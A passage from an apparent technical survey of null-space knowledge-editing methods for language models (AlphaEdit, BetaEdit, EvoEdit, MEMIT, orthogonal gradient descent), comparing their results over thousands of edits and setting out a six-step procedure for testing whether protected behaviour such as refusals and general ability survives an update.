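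| GPT-J | 10,000 | 27.2% | 82.6% | 86.0% |

AlphaEdit failed before MEMIT on Llama and Qwen, which fits the leak measurements, but it lasted much longer than MEMIT on GPT-J, so the projector isn't always harmful. The number of edits possible before failure also varies a lot between models. The dataset matters as well. After 10,000 ZsRE edits on Llama, MEMIT still had an efficacy of 93.2% and BetaEdit 96.6%, while AlphaEdit was at zero.

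BetaEdit also damaged Llama, whose score for neighboring facts fell by more than half, from 21.8% before editing to 10.2% after 10,000 Counterfact edits. This loss hardly showed in the MMLU score, which was 59.0% after 5,000 edits and 57.4% after 10,000.

### Which part of BetaEdit does the work

The ablations remove either the restored penalty or the history keys in the projector. For Llama on Counterfact, either removal reduced efficacy after 5,000 edits from 89.0% to zero. For GPT-J, neither removal lowered efficacy by more than five points, even after 10,000 edits. For Qwen3 on ZsRE, the penalty alone gave 92.7% efficacy after 5,000 edits but was not enough for 10,000.

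Some of these results are hard to reconcile with the main comparison. AlphaEdit has neither component, yet it reached 84.2% on Llama after 5,000 ZsRE edits. Adding only one component reduced that to zero, while adding both raised it to 97.4%. On Counterfact, the version with the penalty and a fixed projector failed at 5,000 edits, although MEMIT, with a similar penalty and no projector, still reached 87.1%. Different penalty strengths might explain this. When Liu and colleagues varied $\lambda_1$, values of 0 and 10 led to collapse, while 10,000 restricted the updates so much that efficacy fell.

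Tests on other editors provide clearer evidence for the refreshed projector. Liu and colleagues added it to MEMIT and two related methods, none of which normally has a projector, and all three remained usable after 10,000 edits on Llama and GPT-J.

### When edits conflict

These editors normally write a fact at the last token of its subject, such as "Tower" in "The Eiffel Tower is in". Different subjects have fairly different keys there. When Liu and colleagues wrote the facts at the prompt's last token instead, editing failed much sooner. On Llama with history keys, efficacy after 300 edits was 54.7%, compared with 96.8% at the subject token. After 2,000 edits, it was zero, compared with 95.6%.

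The last token is often a common word such as "is", so many facts have nearly the same key but need different outputs. History keys then resist the change that the new fact requires. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaEdit+*, calculate how much of a new fact's gap remains after an edit if there is one history key. For keys of length 1 whose dot product has absolute value $s$, both outside the span of the stored inputs, the remaining share is

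$$\frac{\lambda(\lambda+1)}{(\lambda+1)^2 - s^2}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, 9% of the gap remains if the new key is perpendicular to the history key, and 52% remains if the two are identical. With 100 identical history keys, the same calculation gives about 99%, so the edit barely stores the new fact. Without history keys, each edit would overwrite the previous one.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that several edits to one subject cause a similar problem even at the subject token. This seriously limits practical use, since people often want to correct several facts about the same person or company. The issue mostly doesn't arise in Counterfact and ZsRE because each edit has its own subject.

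### AlphaEdit at 5,000 and 10,000 edits

The original AlphaEdit experiments stopped at 3,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan continued to 10,000, in batches of 100. Their efficacy scores on Counterfact were:

| Model | Before editing | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 7.80% | 99.25% | 49.02% | 69.35% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.20% | 97.45% | 48.24% | 47.51% |
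| GPT-2 XL | 22.10% | 99.50% | 49.22% | 48.48% |
| GPT-J | 15.70% | 99.80% | 48.28% | 97.83% |

The measure behind the 49% score only compares the new answer with the old one, so a model that outputs noise gets about 50% even if no edits held. Liu and colleagues require the new answer to be the most probable of all possible outputs, and a ruined model scores about zero. AlphaEdit's 49.02% in one study and 0% in the other could therefore describe equally broken models. For the same reason, AlphaEdit's 69.35% after 10,000 edits is not close to BetaEdit's 73.2%. If some edits held and the rest scored at chance, 69.35% would mean that only about 39% held. The batch sizes also differ, so one study made 100 updates and the other 10,000.

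GPT-J's recovery is probably not real. The standard errors match an evaluation on every edit made so far, so 97.83% means about 9,783 of the 10,000 facts passed. Even if all of the last 5,000 passed, about 4,783 of the first 5,000 must have passed too. Yet only 2,414 of those first 5,000 passed after 5,000 edits. AlphaEdit's formula does not rewrite old facts, so later edits are unlikely to repair thousands of them.

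The recovery more likely reflects a failed run or an evaluation error at 5,000 edits. Liu and colleagues measured 95.9% for AlphaEdit on GPT-J after that many edits, using a stricter criterion. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is an artifact.

The result for Llama 3 8B at 10,000 edits is more reliable. *EvoEdit* (Lyu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports 66.78% efficacy and 51.79% specificity for AlphaEdit on the same model with the same batch size, close to the 69.35% and 52.86% in the reproduction.

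### General ability and refusals

Suresh and Hariharan also tested the models after every 1,000 edits on MMLU, on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a short text) and on XSTest. XSTest mixes dangerous requests, which a model should refuse, with harmless ones that only sound dangerous. The F1 scores for Llama 3 8B, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

| Edits | MMLU | BoolQ | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
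| 2,000 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 4,000 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| 5,000 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 6,000 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| 7,000 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.33 |

MMLU scores declined gradually, but refusal behavior looked intact at 5,000 edits and was gone by 6,000, so a check at 5,000 would not have predicted the loss.

The XSTest score stayed at exactly 0.33 from 6,000 edits on. If the score averages F1 over safe and unsafe requests, and the test has equal numbers of each, a model that treats every request the same way scores 0.33. We can't determine from the score alone whether the edited model refused everything, refused nothing, or produced text too incoherent to classify. Refusing everything and refusing nothing have very different consequences for safety.

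The other three models started at 0.39 to 0.42 on XSTest and soon settled at or near 0.33. Suresh and Hariharan suggest, based on this convergence, that such behavior may be less sensitive to editing than knowledge is. But these three models started near the floor and couldn't fall far, so only Llama 3 8B provides real evidence, and its refusal behavior collapsed.

For Llama 3.2 3B, efficacy was a poor indicator of general damage. The model's MMLU score fell from 0.54 to 0.16 after 1,000 edits and to 0.09 after 2,000, when its efficacy was 97.45%. This drop also contradicts the reproduction's claim that no model collapsed abruptly.

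### Whether the null space fills up

AlphaEdit's projector never changes, so the number of free directions is the same after 10,000 edits as before the first. This means the null space can't literally become saturated, although Suresh and Hariharan suggest that saturation may explain the decline at around 5,000 edits.

The observed failures probably come mainly from accumulated damage, because general ability collapses, and in the measurements by Liu and colleagues both the leak and the total weight change keep growing. The history keys can also act as a soft constraint on new edits, since each one adds to the penalty inside the inverse. If this were the main cause of failure, edits would gradually stop storing new facts, while updates became smaller and general ability stayed intact.

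The constraint needs to be loosened if the model has no room left for new updates, but tightened if damage has accumulated. To tell which explanation applies, an editor can record the norm of each batch's update and the share of the gap that the update closes. These measurements should come from batches before the collapse, because a collapsed model produces large gaps for other reasons.

### EvoEdit's shrinking projector

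EvoEdit, the method that Lyu and colleagues propose, does use up its null space. After each batch, it removes the directions of the new keys from the projector:

1. Multiply the keys of the batch just written, $K_{t-1}$, by the current projector $P_{t-2}$. This leaves the part of the keys that is still unprotected.
2. Compute the singular value decomposition of the result and keep the leading directions, those with singular values above a threshold, as the columns of $Q_{t-1}$.
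3. Set $P_{t-1} = P_{t-2} - Q_{t-1}Q_{t-1}^\top$.

The next update then avoids both the stored inputs and the facts already written, so the formula no longer needs a separate penalty to protect earlier edits. The matrix it has to invert is also only as large as the batch. Computing the updates and projectors for 500 edits to Llama 3 8B, in batches of 100, took 8.9 seconds, compared with 22.0 for AlphaEdit.

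The method protects all recorded keys exactly if the starting projector is exact and step 2 discards no directions. If step 2 uses a threshold to discard directions, the projector can stray from the ideal one. Lyu and colleagues bound this error by a sum with one term per batch, capped at 1, the largest possible difference between two projectors. If each batch contributed 0.01, the bound would reach 1 after 100 batches and no longer exclude any possible error. The guarantee therefore weakens as edits accumulate, as AlphaEdit's does, although the actual error may be much smaller than the bound.

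To show that a fixed projector becomes inadequate, Lyu and colleagues tracked $\|PK_p\|_F$, the norm of the history keys after projection. Under AlphaEdit it kept rising and became orders of magnitude larger than under EvoEdit. They call this null-space drift, but the norm would grow even if all the old keys stayed the same, because $K_p$ gains a column with every edit. With keys of similar length, it would be ten times as large after 10,000 edits as after 100. The measurement shows that AlphaEdit's projector doesn't cover edited facts, but it is weak evidence about whether those facts' keys have moved, which is the separate problem of outdated history keys.

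Retesting old edits gives more direct evidence. Lyu and colleagues wrote 2,000 facts to Llama 3 8B one at a time, then retested the first 100. Accuracy on these facts had dropped by 53% since the hundredth edit under AlphaEdit, compared with 2% under EvoEdit. On reworded prompts, the drops were 34% and 7%. AlphaEdit's penalty on history keys evidently protects old edits much less than EvoEdit's projector does.

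After 10,000 edits in batches of 100, EvoEdit had an efficacy of 98.29% and a specificity of 63.91%, both well above AlphaEdit's. At 2,000 edits the difference was small, with an efficacy of 99.67% for EvoEdit and 98.90% for AlphaEdit. These figures use the measure on which chance is about 50%, so they can't be compared with BetaEdit's. EvoEdit also doesn't restore the penalty on stored inputs, and it hasn't been tested on 10,000 separate updates.

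### The shrinking room for new learning

A projector that protects every past edit eventually leaves no room for new ones. Each edit's key can block one input direction, so 10,000 edits could block up to 10,000 of the 14,336 in Llama 3 8B's down-projection. A new key in a random direction would then keep only about 30% of its squared length. If the squared length it keeps falls from 9 to 2.7, the edit closes 73% of its gap instead of 90%, by the earlier single-fact formula.

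Real keys overlap, so the old facts take up fewer directions, but a new key is more likely to lie in those directions. EvoEdit's score on reworded prompts fell from 94.93% after 2,000 edits to 91.21% after 10,000, so many directions were still free. If all the keys were linearly independent, an exact version of the method would have no free directions left after 14,336 edits.

Continual learning reaches this limit much sooner because each task contributes thousands of inputs instead of one key per fact. In the shuffled-digits experiment by Saha and colleagues, the second layer had no free directions left after six tasks. Kong and colleagues prove a general version of the trade-off, in which a null space with more dimensions allows better learning of the new task but protects the old ones less.

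The AdNS paper also describes how disturbing earlier tasks weakens their later protection. An approximate null space lets a new task disturb the features of earlier tasks. The method then builds its next null space from information that no longer fits those tasks well, so the next update disturbs them further. To counter this, AdNS looks for directions shared by the previous null space and the newly computed one. A previously protected direction is then less likely to be opened to updates because of a slightly inaccurate record.

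This makes the new task harder to learn, so AdNS first trains only a classifier for that task, with the rest of the network frozen, and saves its outputs. During the main training, a penalty keeps the network's outputs close to the saved ones. This helps the network make better use of the remaining directions but doesn't create any new ones.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues instead free some of the protected directions for editing. If a new key has length 1 and its protected part has length $s$, a single edit leaves a fraction $\lambda/(\lambda + 1 - s^2)$ of the gap. With $\lambda = 0.1$, this fraction rises from 9% at $s = 0$ to 34% at $s = 0.9$ and 83% at $s = 0.99$. Their method frees the lowest-energy directions first and stops when the editing objective no longer improves. It also weakens the protection of history keys that closely resemble a new key, which makes sense if the new fact is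 meant to replace the old one.

On a dataset of edits that overlap strongly with preserved knowledge, letting updates use some previously blocked directions again raised efficacy on Llama 3 from 87.75% to 95.55% and specificity from 30.97% to 31.60%. These results are encouraging for difficult edits, but each restored direction also allows more leakage, which can add up over a long series of updates.

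## Testing whether protected behavior survived

Six tests, run in a fixed order, can help determine whether a model's protected behavior survived an update and, if it didn't, which premise failed. They require the original model, the updated model, the stored prompts, and a held-out set of prompts not used to build the projector or choose its threshold.

### Step 1: Measure the leak on the stored inputs

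For each updated layer, $D$ is the difference between the saved weights of the two models, rather than the matrix the editor calculated. The two can differ because saving weights in a 16-bit format rounds them, by up to 0.4% in the common bfloat16 format, and rounding errors don't stay in the null space. Multiplying $D$ by the inputs recorded in the original model, then dividing the size of the result by that of the layer's normal output, gives the ratio $\rho$. The largest leak on any single input matters too.

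For a series of edits, $D$ should cover every edit, as in the leak that Liu and colleagues tracked for BetaEdit, because we can tell little about the total from the latest update alone.

A large leak means the projector failed on the inputs it was built for. The threshold may be too loose, the update may be too large, or the code may have decomposed the wrong matrix. A small leak means only that the layer's outputs barely changed for the inputs it used to receive.

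### Step 2: Measure how far each layer's inputs moved

Run the stored prompts through both models and subtract the activations, prompt by prompt and token by token. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, measured the change at layer $l$ for a prompt $x$ as

$$\|h_l^{\text{edited}}(x) - h_l^{\text{original}}(x)\|_2 .$$

They averaged this over 80 prompts, half about edited facts and half from unrelated tasks. In GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 2, the main changes began at the edited layers. If the earlier layers are untouched, the difference before the first edited layer should be zero. A difference larger than rounding error at that point indicates a mistake in the comparison, such as different tokenization or numerical precision.

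A preservation test works better if it averages over protected prompts only and divides by the length of the original vector, since residual vectors tend to grow with depth.

A small leak in step 1 and a large movement in this step indicate upstream drift, the second term in the earlier two-term split. Multiplying $D$ by the new inputs then shows how strongly the layer's update acts on them. Drift isn't necessarily harmful, so only the output can show whether the protected behavior survived.

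### Step 3: Compare the full output distributions

At each position in a stored prompt, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If these are $p(w)$ before the update and $p'(w)$ afterwards, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

$$\sum_w p(w)\log\frac{p(w)}{p'(w)}.$$

The divergence between the original and edited models' output distributions is zero only if the distributions are identical. Running the original model twice, with different batch sizes, shows how much divergence comes from numerical noise.

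Scores that check answers are much less sensitive, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* They wrote 2,000 facts to Llama 3 8B in one batch with MEMIT, and varied the weight on its penalty for disturbing other knowledge. On Counterfact, they compared the usual specificity score with top-1 overlap, the share of unrelated questions after which the most probable next token stayed the same:

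| Penalty weight | Mean leak at layer 7 | Specificity | Top-1 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0 | 89.3% | 100% |
| 1,500,000 | 0.00017 | 89.7% | 95.4% |
| 150,000 | 0.006 | 89.2% | 86.5% |
| 15,000 (usual value) | 0.096 | 87.7% | 76.8% |
| 150 | 0.356 | 87.1% | 74.1% |

As the penalty was reduced from its strongest setting to its weakest, the leak grew about 2,000-fold and overlap fell by 21 points, but specificity fell by less than three points. Specificity compares only the old answer with the new one, so it misses most other changes.

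AlphaEdit looked similarly safe on specificity, at 87.2%, but its top-1 overlap was 71.2%, lower than MEMIT's at the usual penalty. On ZsRE, AlphaEdit's score on unrelated questions rose from 38.6% to 45.3%, although only 32.6% of the most probable next tokens stayed the same.

That ZsRE score counts how many tokens of the reference answer the model predicts correctly when given the correct preceding tokens. For example, "Institute" is an easy guess after "Massachusetts", whatever the question was. Even on questions where Llama 3's own answer disagreed with the reference, the unedited model got 37.6% of the tokens right.

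A changed token isn't always an error, since a model that used to begin its reply with "The" may now begin with "Paris". On ZsRE, exact matches with the reference answer rose from 0.2% to 6.8% after AlphaEdit, so editing may have taught the model to give shorter answers. Overlap and KL divergence measure only change, so someone still has to read a sample of replies to judge whether the change matters.

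### Step 4: Test prompts and replies outside the record

The stored prompts test only the conditions the projector was built for. The same comparison should then be run on several paraphrases of each prompt, on stored prompts placed next to edited subjects, and on text the model generates. If the protected behavior survives on the stored prompts but not on the paraphrases, input shift is the likely cause.

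In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) created a version of Counterfact that puts the edited statement before each question about a neighboring subject, as in the Louvre experiment. MEMIT and the unedited GPT-J both scored close to their results in that experiment, so this test also has to be run on the unedited model.

The ranking of editors also depended on the test. Fine-tuning one layer with a limit on the size of the change scored lower than MEMIT on the usual prompts (79% to MEMIT's 82%), but higher when the edited statement was placed before the prompt (54% to MEMIT's 40%).

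The two scores compare only two answers, so Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues also measured KL divergence. For MEMIT, it rose about tenfold, to $9.9 \times 10^{-6}$, when the edited statement came first. That value is too small to be the sum in the formula. A sum that small would limit the average change in any token's probability to about 0.2 percentage points, but the gap between the correct and the edited answer moved by 13 points. The code may have averaged the terms over the vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens instead of summing them. KL values from different papers are therefore comparable only if their code computes the same quantity.

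**Generated answers.** Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested edits the way someone would use them, by asking a question and reading the reply. Success rates of about 96% under the usual protocol dropped to 38.5% on average for six editors on Llama 2 7B. Experiments with 3,000 questions on Llama 3 8B show where the difference comes from. For single edits with MEMIT, the score fell with each change to the protocol:

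| Protocol | Success |
|---|---|
| Usual protocol, with the same prompt for editing and testing | 96.5% |
| Task instructions added to the prompt | 90.7% |
| Model reads its own earlier tokens instead of the correct ones | 78.6% |
| Language model judges the answer instead of counting matching tokens | 70.4% |
| Model decides when to stop, instead of stopping at the length of the correct answer | 52.9% |

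Much of the last drop came from models that gave the right answer and then repeated it or added something false.

These figures concern edited facts, but the usual protocol can also hide damage to unrelated facts. After 1,000 separate edits to Llama 3 8B with WISE, which stores edits in a side memory, the score on unrelated questions was 74.3% under that protocol and 10.4% when the model generated its answers. Yang and colleagues didn't test AlphaEdit.

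### Good scores and incoherent text

Suresh and Hariharan's reproduction of AlphaEdit similarly matched the original efficacy and specificity, but the edited model's text was incoherent even with a standard generation function. On Llama 3 8B, consistency was 3.44, compared with 32.40 in the original paper. The unedited model scored 3.55 with the same code, so the measure could show almost no damage from editing.

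The result is a reason to test generated text, but it doesn't prove that AlphaEdit ruins it, because the researchers couldn't rule out another fault in the published code.

A model can get good probability scores and still write incoherent text, because the scores only rank two candidates. In the same study, an unedited Phi-3 model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.014% as the capital of France and "Berlin" 0.017%. Either answer could rank higher while more than 99.9% of the probability is on other outputs.

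A simple check could distinguish damage to the model from a fault in the code. The edited model generates a reply by always choosing the most probable token. The scoring code then processes the prompt and reply in one run, and each reply token should again be the most probable at its position. If the results differ by more than near-ties, that suggests a fault in either the generation code or the scoring code. If they agree but the text is incoherent, the problem probably lies in the edited weights.

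### Counting refusals and answers

A test of refusal behavior needs harmful requests and harmless ones that sound similar, such as "How do I kill a Python process?". Suppose there are 100 of each, and four models respond as follows:

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95 | 90 | 5 |
| Refuses everything | 100 | 0 | 0 |
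| Answers everything | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Writes nonsense | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neither the second nor the fourth model preserved the original behavior, yet both would rank as safest if a study counted only harmful replies, and the second would rank highest if it counted only refusals. An average can also hide the difference, as the XSTest score of 0.33 did in the AlphaEdit reproduction.

It is therefore best to report both rates and to sort replies into refusals, answers and incoherent text. Good scores on math problems rule out blanket refusal, but they don't show how the model responds to harmless requests that mention weapons or killing.

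The results should also be compared prompt by prompt. If a model refuses 95 harmful requests both before and after an update, it could still have started answering five that it used to refuse, while refusing five that it used to answer. Cheng and colleagues make the same point about edited facts, where gains can offset losses and leave the total almost unchanged.

### Damage that MMLU missed

Protected behavior can also include skills that neither fact questions nor general benchmarks measure. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) tested whether editing changes how a model treats documents about unedited facts. This matters for systems that give retrieved documents to a language model.

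Anand made 1,000 Counterfact edits to Qwen2.5 7B Instruct and tested it on 174 unrelated facts that the original model recalled confidently. For each fact, the model read four versions of a passage: one that agreed with the recalled answer, one that presented a different answer as a genuine update, one that simply asserted the different answer, and one that backed that assertion with unsupported authority. Anand measured the log odds between the recalled answer and the alternative, using the same question, passage and answers before and after editing.

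A system could use these log odds to answer only when the model clearly favors one side. Anand therefore sorted the decisions by confidence, calculated the error rate among the most confident 10%, 20% and so on, and averaged over all such cutoffs. The results include a control with random weight changes of matched size:

| Update | MMLU | Perplexity | Rise in average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.75% | 9.80 | 0 |
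| Random changes | 62.50% | 9.90 | 0.5 points |
| LoRA, cautious settings | 62.75% | 28.96 | 10.7 points |
| MEMIT | 60.50% | 11.49 | 10.2 points |
| AlphaEdit | 27.50% | 30.70 | 16.4 points |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. In Anand's main example, the LoRA run, the MMLU score didn't change but perplexity almost tripled, so the model was damaged. Random changes that raised perplexity to 25.97 increased the average error by 8.8 points, almost as much as LoRA did.

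MEMIT reduced the spread of the log odds on passages with a false claim to 62% of the original, so the model distinguished less between facts. Random changes left the spread almost intact, even though they worsened both MMLU and perplexity slightly more than MEMIT did. AlphaEdit's result can't be interpreted this way because its MMLU score was close to the 25% expected from guessing.

The damage did appear in a full retrieval test, where each question came with a correct document, an outdated one and a deliberately misleading one. Accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.4% with MEMIT and to 47.1% with LoRA. The test contains far more conflicting information than ordinary searches do, and it doesn't measure how often users would notice the problem. Still, the drop shows that a model meant to work with retrieved documents needs to be tested with them.

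### Step 5: Repeat the tests during a long series

One test at the end can't show when the damage began, and an early test can't rule out a later collapse. Anand's appendix gives AlphaEdit's MMLU scores for the same 1,000 edits in different orders and batch sizes:

| Batch size | Order of edits | After 100 edits | After 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | First | 61.75% | 22.75% |
| 100 | First | 62.50% | 27.50% |
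| 100 | Second | 63.00% | 24.50% |
| 100 | Third | 63.25% | 51.75% |
| 200 | First | 62.50% | 57.50% |

(The appendix doesn't label the middle three runs with a batch size, but 100 fits their results and Anand's setup for MEMIT.)

After 100 edits, nothing suggested which runs would fail. After 1,000, scores ranged from chance level to a moderate loss, and changing only the order of the edits shifted the score by 27 points. Larger batches did better, but batch sizes 50 and 200 had one run each, so edit order could explain part of the improvement. The main text gives only the 27.50% figure. Anand also reports that every edit still succeeded and that scores on neighboring facts looked normal in the collapsed runs.

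A practical schedule is to measure the leak, the norm of the total update, and the KL divergence on a few hundred prompts after every batch. The slower tests can run at fixed intervals and whenever one of these numbers jumps. Each comparison should be with the original model rather than the previous checkpoint. Saving the weights at each checkpoint makes it possible to find the batch after which a behavior disappeared.

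### Step 6: Apply the layers' updates separately

If the whole-network tests fail, the saved weight differences can show whether one layer is responsible. Each edited layer needs two test runs, one with only that layer's update added to the original model and one with every update except that layer's, so five edited layers require ten runs.

Anand measured the spread of the log odds after applying MEMIT's updates to all five layers, to each layer alone, and to all but one layer. The full update reduced the spread to 0.62 of its original value. Any single layer's update left it between 0.97 and 1.03, and the five separate reductions summed to about 0.03, compared with 0.38 for the full update. With any one layer left out, the spread was between 0.79 and 0.85, which recovered about half of the loss. Testing the layers only one at a time would have missed the harm.

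This doesn't prove that the updates interact through upstream drift. The harm could also depend on the total amount of change, with little effect until that amount is large. For example, if harm grew with the cube of the number of updated layers, updating one layer out of five would cause 1/125 of the harm of updating all five, and updating four would cause 64/125, about half. Anand's results look much like this pattern.

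Applying all five updates at a fifth of their strength would be a useful further control. If the harm disappears, the size of the updates probably explains much of the result. If most of the harm remains, the combination of layers matters more. MEMIT also has no projector, so the experiment still needs to be repeated with a null-space editor.

Leaving out one layer's update also has a side effect, because later layers then receive inputs for which the editor didn't design their updates.

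### From patterns to causes

| Pattern | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Large leak in step 1 | Loose threshold, large update or faulty projector | Compare with a run that has no projector |
| Small leak in step 1, large movement in step 2 and large change in step 3 | Upstream drift | Measure the leak again on the new inputs |
| Small results in steps 1 and 2, large change in step 3 | A changed parameter outside the projector, a missing token position, or amplification in later layers | Compare all parameters, then follow the change layer by layer |
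| Large movement in step 2, small change in step 3 | Drift that later layers cancel or ignore | Test paraphrases and longer replies |
| Stored prompts pass, paraphrases fail | Input shift | Add paraphrases to the stored prompts |
| Prompts pass alone but fail next to an edited subject | Attention to changed tokens | Test the original model in the same context |
| Probability scores pass, generated text fails | Errors that build up during generation, or a code fault | Score the generated tokens with the other program |
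| Early checkpoints pass, later ones fail | Accumulated leaks or outdated recordings | Compare old and fresh recordings |
| Each layer's update is harmless alone, but not all together | Interaction between layers, or total size | Apply the full update at reduced strength |

Several causes can occur together, so the right-hand column matters as much as the middle one.

### How many prompts and runs

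A claim that behavior was preserved needs a maximum acceptable loss, chosen before the test. Finding no statistically significant difference isn't enough, because a small test will rarely detect a difference even when one exists.

When both models answer the same questions, the uncertainty depends on how many answers flip between right and wrong. If a share $f$ of $n$ answers flips and the gains and losses nearly balance, the 95% margin on the net change is about $1.96\sqrt{f/n}$. The number of questions needed is then:

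| Share of answers that flip | For a margin of 2 points | For a margin of 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 190 | 770 |
| 10% | 960 | 3,800 |
| 30% | 2,900 | 11,500 |

Anand's MMLU scores are all multiples of 0.25%, which would fit a test with 400 questions. If a tenth of the answers flipped between right and wrong, the score could stay the same even if the model's underlying accuracy had risen or fallen by about three points.

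When testing for rare failures such as harmful replies, zero failures in $n$ independent prompts mean the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about $3/n$. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes 300 prompts with no failures, and ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes 3,000. Paraphrases of one request aren't independent, so $n$ should be the number of separate requests or facts tested.

Testing on more prompts doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from differences between runs. Suresh and Hariharan report standard errors for 2,000 cases, such as 0.64 points for specificity on Llama 3, but these apply to one edited model and don't show how results would vary if the edits were made in another order. Closed-form editors such as AlphaEdit can return the same weights every time if given the same inputs, so repeated runs need to vary the order or sample of edits.

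If three runs all pass, the true failure rate could still be as high as 63% at the 95% confidence level. The limit falls to 45% with five passing runs and 26% with ten, and it takes 29 to bring it below 10%. Someone who plans to deploy one edited model can skip the repeated runs and test that model thoroughly. Repeated runs are necessary to support a claim that a method preserves behavior, and five runs with every result reported would be a reasonable minimum for a first study.

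## Constraining the network's output instead of each layer

A layer-by-layer method keeps each layer's output fixed so that the network's output stays fixed too. The alternative is to limit the change in the network's output directly, using its derivatives or its predictions. This accounts for how a change in one layer passes through the others. But the guarantees based on derivatives hold only for small updates, and most versions that are computationally practical for language models again treat layers, or even single weights, separately.

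### Orthogonal gradient descent

*Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues, 2019) introduces OGD, a method that projects the update to all layers together. Let $\theta$ be all the trainable weights and $f(x;\theta)$ one output of the network on a stored input $x$, such as the score of the correct class. The gradient $\nabla f$ is the direction in weight space along which this output changes fastest. After each task, OGD computes and saves this gradient for a sample of examples. During later tasks, it removes from every training step the part in the span of the saved gradients.

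A Taylor expansion shows what this protects:

$$f(x;\theta+\Delta) = f(x;\theta) + \nabla f^\top \Delta + \tfrac12 \Delta^\top H \Delta + \dots$$

Here $\Delta$ is the update and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. OGD makes the first-order term $\nabla f^\top\Delta$ zero. For two linear layers, the change in the output is

$$\underbrace{W^2D^1x + D^2W^1x}_{\text{first order}} + \underbrace{D^2D^1x}_{\text{second order}}.$$

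The first-order part contains the upstream drift from layer 1, passed through the old second layer, and the leak in layer 2. OGD allows both to be nonzero as long as they cancel. The interaction between the two updates is second order, so OGD doesn't control it.

In the earlier two-layer example, the drift was 0.2, the leak 0.3 and the interaction 0.6 on the input $(1, 0.1)$. Applying OGD to the same updates, with both stored inputs protected, gives

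$$D^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -5/3 \\ 0 & 1/3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad D^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 4/3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The drift is now $-0.133$ and the leak $+0.133$, so they cancel and leave only an interaction of 0.044. The output moves from 1.1 to 1.144, compared with 2.2 under the layer-by-layer projectors. The projected update is also shorter, but shrinking the original update to the same length would still change the output by about 0.5.

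### Large updates and outdated gradients

If $\beta$ bounds the curvature of the output between the old and new weights, the remaining change is at most $\tfrac12\beta\|\Delta\|^2$. Doubling the update in the example quadruples the error, from 0.044 to 0.18. The guarantee from an exact null space at every layer holds for updates of any size, so neither guarantee is stronger in every respect.

Smaller training steps don't solve this on their own. OGD saves its gradients at the end of each task because the old data may not be available later. All later steps are perpendicular to the same saved gradients, so $\Delta$ in the bound is the total movement since the gradients were saved. Ten steps, each a tenth as long, add up to the same update and the same error. If the method recomputed the gradients after every step, each step would cause roughly a hundredth of the error, and all ten together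 about a tenth.

If the output is a linear function of the weights, the gradients never change, so the guarantee is exact for updates of any size. Linear regression is the simplest case, and *The Ideal Continual Learner* (2023) analyzes OGD for it. Very wide neural networks can come close to this behavior. In the *neural tangent kernel* setting, theorists replace the network with its linear approximation around the starting weights, which becomes accurate as the width goes to infinity. *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent* (Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama, 2020) proves that in this setting OGD never changes the output on a sample whose gradient is in memory.

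To see how much outdated gradients matter in practice, they also tested OGD+, which keeps some old examples and recomputes their gradients after each task. The last two columns give the average loss of accuracy on earlier tasks, in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Trainable weights per example | OGD | OGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | 2 | 9.71 | 5.98 |
| Rotated MNIST | 2 | 17.77 | 8.57 |
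| Split CIFAR-100 | 28 | 20.86 | 21.59 |
| CUB200 (bird species) | 1,166 | 12.99 | 12.89 |

Recomputing the gradients helped a lot on the first two benchmarks, but part of the gain could come from protecting more directions, because the printed algorithm adds the new gradients to the old ones. Recomputing made no clear difference on the other two. Bennani and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of weights per example, which should keep the gradients more stable. The remaining forgetting probably comes mostly from examples outside the memory, which the theorem doesn't cover.

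### What OGD costs

Each saved gradient has one entry per trainable weight and protects a single number. The five down-projections that AlphaEdit changes in Llama 3 8B together have 294 million weights, so storing one gradient in a 16-bit format takes 0.59 GB, and storing a thousand takes 587 GB. Protecting the whole next-token distribution at one token position could require 4,096 gradients, one for each coordinate of the model's final vector.

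Farajtabar and colleagues save only the gradient of the correct class's score. That score can stay the same while another class's score rises above it, which changes the predicted class. In their tests, this version still did slightly better than the versions that use all the scores.

They trained a small network on five tasks in a row and compared OGD with two other methods. A-GEM stores examples instead of gradients and corrects steps that would raise the average loss on them. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalizes changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. OGD and A-GEM each had room for 200 items. The accuracies on the first task, after training on all five, were:

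| Method | Permuted MNIST | Rotated MNIST | Split MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 60.6% | 62.9% | 88.2% |
| EWC | 64.5% | 61.9% | 90.2% |
| A-GEM | 85.5% | 72.6% | 92.9% |
| OGD | 79.5% | 75.6% | 98.6% |
| Training on all tasks together | 93.2% | 92.1% | 99.6% |

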